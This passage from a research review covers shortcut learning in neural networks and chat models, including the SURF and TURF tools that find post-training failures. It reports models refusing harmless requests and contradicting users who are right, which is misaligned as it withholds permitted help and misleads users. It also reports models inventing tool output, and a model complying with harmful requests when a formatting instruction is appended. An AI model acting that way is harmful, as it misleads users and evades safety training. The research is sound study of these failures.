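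In experiments, the researchers gave networks one simple cue and up to 249 complex, five-band cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled the values of one kind of cue across the test examples. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues at once had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Networks also relied on the simpler cue in pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. They used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

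The simple cue can win even when it is less reliable. In another dataset, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while many seven-band cues were always right. The trained networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored 98–99.9% on the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of those the cue got wrong.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one cue, little error remains to drive the learning of another. This is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In the toy model, the error is 50% before training and 0.7% once the training score reaches 5. A second cue that became usable only then would receive weight changes about 75 times smaller than those at the start.

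Making the larger cue stronger also weakens the smaller one. The training score in the toy model is *c*(*a*² + 1), and the smaller cue's weight is *c*. At a training score of 5, that weight is 2.5 when *a* = 1, but 1 when *a* = 2 and 0.5 when *a* = 3. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses this effect as its definition. If *s*₁ is the strength of feature 1 and *z*₂\* is the fully trained network's response to feature 2, feature 1 starves feature 2 when

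d*z*₂\* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the two overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof assumes two labels, the standard cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. Such a network barely changes its internal features during training, which limits how far the proof applies to language models.

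The paper also tests a more ordinary network with 500 hidden units. Its training points formed two classes in a plane, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor switching to Adam changed this, so Adam's advantage reported in *The Rich and the Simple* does not appear in every setting.

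### A shortcut against an XOR rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that does learn new features. Training adjusts both of its layers. The intended rule is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. For example, suppose short reviews contain either "good" or "bad", with or without "not". A review is negative if it contains exactly one of "not" and "bad", as in "not good" or just "bad". If all four combinations are equally common, neither word alone helps predict whether a review is negative.

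The inputs consist of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. Two of them determine the label by the XOR rule. A third is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a share λ of the examples, and the rest are random. The network trains on fresh batches of examples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that estimates each step from a batch. The theorem describes what happens as *d* grows, and its main assumptions are:

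- the step size η is much smaller than 1/log³(*d*);
- the number of neurons is much larger than log⁵(*d*) but at most polynomial in *d*;
- the starting weights have a small size θ, and each batch has many more than *d* log⁶(*d*)/θ² examples;
- λ is much smaller than 1/log(*d*), so counterexamples become vanishingly rare as *d* grows.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*) for a large constant *C*, the trained network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − *d*^(−*C*) of the examples that agree with the shortcut and misclassifies at least the same fraction of counterexamples. With very small starting weights, this holds after a number of steps proportional to log(*d*)/η, which would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. With larger starting weights, it takes fewer steps, by a factor of log log(*d*).

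In the first phase of training, the network's responses to the shortcut and to the XOR feature both grow by a roughly constant proportion per step. But the shortcut gets an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √*d*, so it soon determines almost all predictions. In the second phase, the network is already confident about most examples, and the growth of the XOR feature slows exponentially. This resembles gradient starvation, although the proof does not need the linear approximation. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves, under somewhat different assumptions, that a two-layer network's features cluster around a few directions early in training regardless of the hidden layer's size, so more neurons do not necessarily give the network more kinds of features at that stage.

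The second phase requires counterexamples to be vanishingly rare, but the first does not. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough constant λ, some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had reported the same split into separate subnetworks and found that simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations slowed learning of the intended feature.

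For an idealised single neuron that has already learned the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR feature grows:

*R*(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 with 10% counterexamples, 0.09 with 1%, and 0.014 with 0.1%, which is about 29 times slower than with 10%. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' observation that BERT's accuracy on HANS was still rising long after its accuracy on ordinary items had levelled off.

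### How pretraining changes the winner

These theorems concern small networks that start from random weights, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning from pretrained weights. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that pretraining can change which cue the model learns. The experiments used RoBERTa, now outdated, and 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has this feature, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, so a model has to identify the main verb. The surface features included whether a sentence contains "the", whether it exceeds a certain length and whether it is in title case.

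The two features always agreed in each task's training data and always conflicted in its test data, which used sentences from different templates. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, from −1 (the model always follows the surface feature) to 1 (it always follows the linguistic one). They also fine-tuned each model on every feature separately, to rule out cases where it could not learn one of the two.

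One study pretrained 12 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base model, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words. Most of the models could learn all the linguistic features, though two were difficult for models pretrained on less than 100 million words. But when a linguistic feature and a surface feature both fit the training data, the 12 models mostly learned the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic one. For instance, it usually ignored the word "the", even though the word predicted every training label. It still followed the surface feature much of the time.

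The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models pretrained on a billion words generally switched to the linguistic feature between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million switched between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never completed the switch. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences to switch.

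Pretraining therefore seems to teach a model to detect a linguistic feature well before it teaches the model to rely on it. The comparison with RoBERTa-base is less clean than the one among the other models, because RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on other sources of text. Among the surface features, most models made little use of sentence length, even without counterexamples, but relied much more on title case than on the linguistic features.

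### How easily a model can extract a cue

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict how many counterexamples a model needs. Their predictor is extractability, which they measure by minimum description length (MDL). A classifier learns to detect a feature from successively larger blocks of data, and after each block it predicts the labels in the next. The MDL is the total number of bits needed to correct its predictions. If the classifier quickly becomes accurate, the MDL is low and the feature is easy to extract. To compare a shortcut with the intended feature, the researchers calculated

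relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature)

A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

The first experiments trained a small neural network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept failing even with a large share of counterexamples.

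The 20 English feature pairs came from three grammatical rules. One rule is that "ever" normally needs a negative context, and the corresponding shortcut was the presence of a negative word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" fits both the rule and the shortcut. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample to the shortcut because it has a negative word but is ungrammatical.

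The researchers fine-tuned five models on 2,000 sentences with different shares of counterexamples, and recorded the lowest share at which each model learned the rule almost perfectly. The more extractable the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation (−1 would be a perfectly opposite order) was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even without counterexamples.

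Part of this relationship may come from how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. In the English experiments, they estimated the intended feature's MDL by training a classifier to separate counterexamples from sentences that had both features. A fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction to reject the shortcut. On the number sequences, this method gave estimates similar to those of a more independent one, but the researchers say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this work to reinforcement learning.

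### Contests among 37 features

A 2026 study of feature strength made many more comparisons with a current type of model. Its author chose 37 features that a text can have or lack, from simple marks such as a planted emoji to qualities such as lying or harmful advice. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could occur in all four combinations. For each of these pairs, the author trained models on data that matched the two features in both possible ways, which gave 1,326 comparisons. Most of them used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

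For example, one test compared two cues, a passage's language and whether it contains code. The model learned to distinguish Spanish passages with code from English passages without it, so either cue alone predicted every label.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Held out |
| English | Held out | Training, label Y |

The model is tested on the two combinations missing from the training data, Spanish prose and English code. If it labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it has learned to distinguish the languages. If it does the opposite, it has learned to detect code. In this experiment, the model learned to distinguish the languages.

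The study measured confidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an answer. The score in the toy model is also a log-odds, so a value of 3 again means about 95%. The margin of a contest is the average log-odds in favour of feature A over the two held-out cells. The author found that a single number for each feature, called its strength *S*, predicts the margin well:

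margin(A, B) ≈ *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>

The rule works similarly to chess ratings. To use invented numbers, if language beats code by 4 and code beats lying by 3, the rule predicts that language will beat lying by about 7.

To test the rule, the author repeatedly left out one pair, fitted the strengths to the others and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations without changing the model. Each feature still appeared in many other pairs, so the test shows that strengths carry over to a new pairing, but not that they can be predicted for a new feature.

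The strongest features included Spanish versus English and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits throughout a passage. Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the model was trained to distinguish false passages in an emotional tone from true ones in a flat tone. It relied on tone, so it classified an entirely false passage in a flat tone with the true ones. With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features were stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, but only harmfulness gained much.

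The ranking was similar in four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98–0.99 for probes and 0.82–0.92 for fine-tuning. In an earlier set of 21 features, the same features usually won whether models were trained to assign labels or to change their behavior, for example by writing cheerfully for one kind of input and gloomily for another. The ranking was less consistent when six features competed at once.

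### Where the strengths come from

For probes, the study's explanation is almost the same as the two-weight calculation. Suppose that feature A shifts the average activations of a passage by a vector *u* or −*u*, and feature B shifts them by *v* or −*v*. The training passages then lie around *u* + *v* and −(*u* + *v*), and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction *u* + *v*. A held-out passage in which the features conflict lies around *u* − *v*, so its score is proportional to

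(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|²

The feature that shifts the activations more is learned, and its size enters the formula as a square, as in *a*² − 1. Measured probe strengths followed this pattern closely, even for artificial features such as text in capital letters.

In fine-tuning, a feature's strength was less closely related to its effect on the activations, with a rank correlation of 0.63 when the author averaged the activations over the whole passage. Planted marks were much stronger than their effect on this average would predict, perhaps because a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to one odd word in a long text. When the author measured the activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, the correlation rose to 0.85.

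A feature's strength also depends on which of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text, a probe reads. The language of the text was strong in the early layers, weak in the middle and strongest in the late ones. Whether the text argues for a position was strong in the middle layers and weak in the early and late ones. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were weak in every layer.

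The author also tried to change which feature was learned. Making the weaker feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, moved the margin of fine-tuned models by about 3.7 on average. This reversed 58% of the near-ties, but a shift of that size is too small to reverse the clear results, which had margins of 10 to 30. The margin of probes moved by only 0.22. A prompt that told the model which feature to classify usually moved fine-tuned models towards that feature, so it is a possible remedy, but it hardly affected probes.

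After passages from a third, previously held-out cell were added, with labels that followed the weaker feature, fine-tuned models handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. Mahajan and colleagues' theorem allows this kind of recovery in principle. It generally failed when the original difference in strength exceeded about 12.7, mostly for features such as lying. The effect of adding scattered counterexamples instead depended on their number, not their share of the data, as with the planted documents in pretraining.

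### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

If the strength of the two features alone determined which one is learned, it would not matter how the training data paired their values. The formula for probes implies this, because replacing *v* with −*v* leaves |*u*|² − |*v*|² unchanged. Fine-tuned models mostly behaved this way, but there were clear exceptions. For example, the model learned mood when trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy.

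Reversing the correlation also changed which feature was learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in parentheses. This change usually occurred when the two features had related effects on the activations, but many pairs of related features didn't show it, and the author found no conclusive explanation. It rarely occurred with probes.

Results were also unpredictable when two cues were nearly equal. The toy model gives each label a 50% probability when equal cues conflict. In fine-tuning, about 40% of the runs with closely matched cues produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label, regardless of its cues. Sometimes a second run on the same data produced a model that relied on the other cue.

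The study's findings are less certain than its precise figures imply. An AI system did most of the work, and other language models wrote and checked the passages. The author spot-checked the data and reran parts of the analysis but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%.

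### Simple, large or easy to extract?

Simplicity, as Shah and colleagues define it, predicts very well which cue a model learns from artificial data, where researchers can count the pieces of a decision boundary. It is much less useful on its own for language. Sentence length is a simple property, but Warstadt and colleagues' models mostly did not use it. More pretraining also changed which features the models learned, even though the complexity of the features stayed the same. The choice must therefore depend on how simple a cue is in the model's activations after pretraining.

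This makes simplicity hard to separate from ease of extraction. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives evidence linking ease of extraction to generalisation. It measured how well a linear rule could capture a relation between facts in a model's activations before fine-tuning, and how well the model generalised on that relation afterwards. Across 17 relations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 0.94 for the smaller MiniCPM5. However, the relations were not competing cues for the same label.

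A cue's size has the most direct experimental support as a predictor of whether it is learned. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) amplified one of two features without changing how well it predicted the label. When both were right 90% of the time, networks relied on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was less accurate. An image network also favoured objects that covered more pixels. But in Shah and colleagues' theorem, a simple cue is learned even though it separates the labels by less, so size in the input is not enough to predict which cue is learned. Size in the activations is a better predictor, but for probes this is partly true by construction, because those activations are a probe's only input.

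Networks also tend to represent simple cues more strongly. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network's activations remain biased towards some features even after it has learned all of them, depending on how complex the features are and when it learned them. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the harder feature first narrows the gap, but that learning order does not fully explain it. Networks do not always learn shortcuts faster than the true label. In one test on the bird photographs, reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the network learned one shortcut faster than the label and another more slowly.

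No study has compared all three measures on the same contests, and the published correlations are with different outcomes, so we can't use them to tell which measure is best. For fine-tuned language models, the most promising measure so far is how much a cue changes the activations at the point where the model answers. It is easy to calculate before training and agreed well with the strengths of 37 varied features. Results from several older models support extractability, but measuring it requires training a classifier many times on each feature. Neither measure can predict the reversals, in which the same two features compete in the same model and which one it learns depends only on how the training data pair them.

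## Do chat models learn shortcuts from the way their training data is assembled?

Developers usually assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each intended to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. These datasets come from different people and programs, so their prompts also differ in wording and format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray and colleagues, February 2026) calls these datasets "chunks" and argues that chat models learn to use the incidental differences between them to choose a behaviour.

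### How a dataset's style becomes a cue

Suppose the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, and formal prompts are rare in the rest of the training data. The combined data then has many formal prompts that need code and almost none that need an ordinary answer, so formal language predicts that the right response contains code. A developer who checked only the coding dataset would find nothing wrong, because every prompt in it asks for code. The correlation appears only in the combined data, which, as Murray and colleagues point out, developers may never audit as a whole.

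In most of the classification tasks that researchers use to study shortcuts, each input has one right label. A chat model's behaviours are all appropriate in some situations, and the model has to learn when to use each. For example, solving riddles is a useful ability, but Anthropic's Opus 4.5 used it on a user who needed help. The user said they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that the boy's friend was crying. The model treated this as a riddle and answered that the "stubborn boy" was a donkey.

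*idSCD* (2026) uses the links that a classifier has learned between keywords and labels to infer whether a particular dataset was part of the training mixture.

### How SURF searches for failures

Such failures are hard to find by hand, because nobody knows in advance which incidental features matter. Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to automate the search. It needs only a model's responses to prompts, so it also works on models whose training data is secret.

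A search starts with a rubric, which is a written description of one kind of failure, and a pool of attributes. An attribute is a short description of a feature that a prompt can have, such as being in Russian or demanding a yes-or-no answer. The researchers extracted their attributes from the prompts in the fine-tuning data of the open chat model Tülu 3. SURF then repeats five steps:

1. It draws up to five attributes for each new prompt.
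2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
3. The model under test responds.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores from 0 to 100 how badly the response violates the rubric.
5. SURF stores the highest-scoring prompts found so far and raises the chance of drawing their attributes in the next round.

In the first round, every attribute has the same chance. After that, the weight of an attribute *a* is the sum of the scores *s* of all stored prompts that have it:

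*w*(*a*) = Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>, over the stored prompts *j* with attribute *a*

Suppose SURF has stored two prompts, with scores of 90 and 70. Both contain a yes-or-no question, and the second also mentions a historical event. The yes-or-no attribute then has a weight of 160, and the historical one has a weight of 70. If these were the only attributes, SURF would draw the yes-or-no attribute about 70% of the time.

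A round typically has 360 prompts, and the scores usually settle after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches tend to end with different kinds of prompts, so the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel and kept the highest-scoring results.

The judge's scores are meant to exceed 70 only when the failure is unambiguous. In a search for cases where a model wrongly contradicts the user, one response scored 31 for raising concerns about the sources in a request about Soviet pamphlets. Another scored 73 for calling the names in a user's account of their career suspiciously generic. A third scored 91 for dismissing a question about China's Veterans' Law as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt" (a jailbreak is a trick to make a model break its rules).

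The judge, Opus 4.5, is a weak point of the method. Murray and colleagues report no comparison between its scores and human scores. The rubric for contradictions also gives a faulty example of a significant violation, a response denying that Eli Whitney invented the light bulb. Whitney did not invent it, so a judge that followed this example could penalise a model for correcting a false claim.

### What the searches found

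The researchers searched seven models for five kinds of failure: writing unneeded code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's other needs (such as support when distressed), using irrelevant mathematics, contradicting a user who was right, and refusing a harmless request. Each search produced 75 final results, and the table shows the percentage that violated the rubric.

| Model | Refusal | Analysis | Contradiction | Code | Mathematics |
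|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages describe prompts that a program selected because they caused failures, so they are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use. A typical run has 15 parallel searches of 5 to 15 rounds each, which adds up to between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. A model that wrongly refused only 75 of them could still have 100% in the refusal column. A low figure also does not prove that a model is free of the problem. GPT-5.1 has 0% for code, but in one of the paper's examples it turned a list of everyday rules, such as going for a walk if it is sunny, into a Python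 program.

The figures are also a poor basis for ranking the models. Because the attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, the searches may have been better at finding Tülu 3's failures, and it has the highest rate in three of the five columns. Opus 4.5 judged all the models' responses, including its own, and it has the lowest rates for contradictions and refusals. All the companies in the table have also continued to develop their models, and recent benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which the study could not cover.

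Murray and colleagues write that refusals and contradictions had the highest average rates, and suggest that these behaviours are harder to confine because they directly oppose helpfulness. Their table supports that ranking only for refusals, which average 73%. Contradictions average 33%, well below the 65% for analysis that ignores the user's other needs.

Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a function called "purchaseVoucher" that would work like an existing function for listing invoices, and warned that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. The researchers attribute this to the financial vocabulary. Gemini 3 received a message from someone with severe cancer, a three-year-old son and large debts, who asked which choice best fitted a list of abstract principles. It went through the principles one by one and listed arguments against treatment. The user had asked for an analysis, but a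 person in that situation also needs a response that acknowledges what they are facing.

A search that keeps the worst of tens of thousands of responses will collect some flukes. To check for this, the researchers took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version. Apart from the mathematics searches, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. Most of the failures were therefore repeatable, although many prompts did not cause one every time.

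### The sums that Haiku 4.5 rejects

Murray and colleagues examined one failure in more detail, Haiku 4.5's rejection of the correct sum 5+8=13. When they asked the same kind of question about many pairs of small numbers, Haiku rejected most of the sums. The exceptions were sums where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Sonnet 4.5 did the same, but less consistently.

They then asked Haiku about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The table shows a selection.

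| Wording | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% |

Replacing "true" with "correct" changed the share from 0% to 100%, and adding a pair of brackets also made the model accept the sum. The researchers found no clear pattern of grammar or formatting in the results. Haiku also always answered "no" when they asked whether 2+5≠7. That is right, but the model also answered "no" to some wordings of the opposite question. The form of the question apparently influenced the first word of the response more than the arithmetic did.

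The study doesn't establish where Haiku learned this. The rubric mentions a suspicion that developers overtrained models to reject invented facts and conspiracy theories, but testing it would require Claude's post-training data, which Anthropic has not released. The failures of all the closed models in the study are well documented, but their cause is inferred from what the researchers found in Tülu 3.

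### How TURF traces a failure to the data

The research institute Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 and released all the data it used. The supervised fine-tuning set has about 940,000 examples. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), to find which of these examples might have caused a failure.

To prepare the data, TURF has a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every response. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. The researchers first tried embedding whole prompts, but found it hard to separate a prompt's meaning from its form.

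When a model fails on a prompt, the tracing works as follows:

1. A language model describes the bad response in ten ways without seeing the rubric. With the rubric in view, it tended to write empty descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. A second language model reads the rubric and picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
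4. It looks up the prompts that belong to those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs.
5. It describes the failing prompt in the same way. The feature whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one example, a user asked a model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, but the model wrote a long answer with code. Among the 1,000 closest matches, TURF counted 847 hits for prompts that mention a programming concept, 312 for prompts that mention Python and 3 for prompts in Korean. The mention of programming probably outweighed the explicit instruction.

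A high count is only a reason to investigate further, because TURF doesn't correct for how common a feature is. If 80% of all training prompts had some feature, about 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen examples would have it. Even a real correlation in the data doesn't prove that the model uses it. Other researchers can repeat part of the tracing because the study's first author has posted embeddings for Tülu 3's response descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

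### Formal words, a phone and the maker's name

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded prompts with unrequested code, even when the question is about language. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. The other 300 or so may include counterexamples, but evidently too few to prevent the failure. Murray and colleagues did not retrain the model without the formal coding prompts, so the evidence for this cause is correlational.

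A much smaller group of examples can also have a noticeable effect. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts (about 0.02%) teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, yet the model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. TURF's count for questions about an AI model's creator was 212, which is low only because the data contain so few of them. The model should have had some information about its competitors, since Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and the training data for Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, extend to December of that year. The 220 prompts taught the model to answer "Ai2", but not to limit that answer to questions about Tülu 3.

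The refusals tied to "iPhone 13" came from an even narrower set of training examples, which the researchers found with a keyword search. In several of them, the response declines to give technical details of the phone. These examples were presumably meant to teach the model to refuse requests for confidential information, but Tülu 3 learned to refuse many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Apple released the phone in 2021, so Llama 3.1's training data is recent enough to cover it. The product name is an easy cue because it occurs in every one of these examples and probably in few others, whereas the model would have to infer from the content of each request whether the information is confidential.

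In another case, some of the training examples were bad because they answered an ordinary question with a short story. When a parent asks how to interest a child in reading, for instance, the response is a story titled "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 learned to answer short, simple questions this way, and did so in about 8% of responses to the prompts tested. Unlike in the other cases, the data contained no sensible rule for when to write a story. The model copied a mistake and associated it with the kind of prompt in which it occurred.

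### How formatting changes test scores

Two of the traced cues lower the model's score on problems it can otherwise solve. One is LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. About 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples come from the mathematics dataset NuminaMath, where 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. LaTeX therefore strongly indicates that a mathematics prompt comes from NuminaMath, which would supply about 97% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX even if the other datasets combined were ten times its size.

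The source matters because 65% of NuminaMath's responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it invents the program's output. To test whether LaTeX triggers this, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset without changing their meaning, for example by putting dollar signs around the numbers. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

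The other cue comes from training examples that ask the model to extract information from a text. These prompts have a distinctive layout, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and usually ask for a brief answer such as "YES" or "No". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this layout but did not ask for brief answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and it often gave a single word instead of working through the problem. Its accuracy dropped by 14%.

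To check whether the new layout made the questions harder for any model, the researchers gave both versions to Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training. Its response length and accuracy barely changed, so Tülu 3's training data is the most likely cause. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the benchmark's layout resembles part of the training data, and a low score may reflect a badly chosen way of answering rather than a lack of reasoning ability.

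### What happens when the data change

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or add training examples and train the model again. Murray and colleagues did this for two of Tülu 3's behaviours. The simpler one is ending answers to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The parts are labelled "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B", and over 100,000 training examples contain both this format and the phrase. When a prompt has the two-part format, the response has a 93% probability of containing the phrase.

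Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. With other mixtures, the models learned how frequent the phrase was as well as when to use it. The phrase does not affect the answers, which makes it a clean but harmless test case.

The second experiment concerns a failure that matters. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts, called CoCoNot, that teach the model to push back when a user is mistaken. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

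A model can fit the 250 examples by checking whether the person really invented the thing, or by contradicting every question that asks when a named person invented something. The two rules give different answers only when the person did invent it. The researchers therefore trained models on different numbers of false-invention questions, mixed with different numbers of true-invention questions that had normal answers. The models rejected fewer true claims when the data contained fewer false-invention questions or more true-invention questions.

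With either change, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case, so the counterexamples corrected the rule without removing the behaviour the developers wanted. The result also suggests that the model could recognise most false inventions with little help from these examples.

The researchers also varied the number of false-invention questions with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Leaving the rest out made the models less likely to reject true claims in general. The failure thus came partly from a narrow link between the question format and a denial, and partly from a broader tendency to contradict users, which the models learned from thousands of differently worded examples. Auditing only the 250 questions would have missed this second source.

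### Model size

To compare how strongly a cue affects behaviour in models of different sizes, Murray and colleagues added the cue to otherwise similar prompts and calculated how much more often the behaviour occurred. For example, Tülu 3 tends to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, it lists all eight and mentions Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number. To measure this effect, the researchers translated short English questions into Malay and calculated the increase in short answers.

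They applied this measure to three cues in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same supervised fine-tuning data. Besides the use of Malay or Indonesian, the cues were the phrase "Write a Python function", which made the model give code without any introduction, and a story about a character in a mathematics problem, which led to a particular solution format. The smallest model followed the cues most consistently, but the differences between sizes showed no obvious pattern. All three models had clearly learned the cues, so a 50-fold increase in size did not remove the problem. However, three cues are too few to establish a trend, and all three affect style more than correctness.

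### Training after supervised fine-tuning

After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ai2 released a copy of the model after each stage, so Murray and colleagues could follow three cues through the whole process. Some of the effects grew and others shrank, but they generally did not disappear. The model still invented SymPy results after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, although this stage rewarded correct answers.

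The researchers could not find a rule that predicted which effects would grow. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes a method in *predictive data debugging* that predicts from a preference dataset which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. The method's predictions account for about 90% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.9).

Murray and colleagues' tracing covers only supervised fine-tuning data, and their ablations leave out the full reinforcement learning process, so TURF would miss a cue that first arises in a later stage. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found such a case in the preference data of OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with a set of harmful requests. After DPO on that preference data, it still refused the requests on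 their own, but complied about 7% of the time when they were followed by a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

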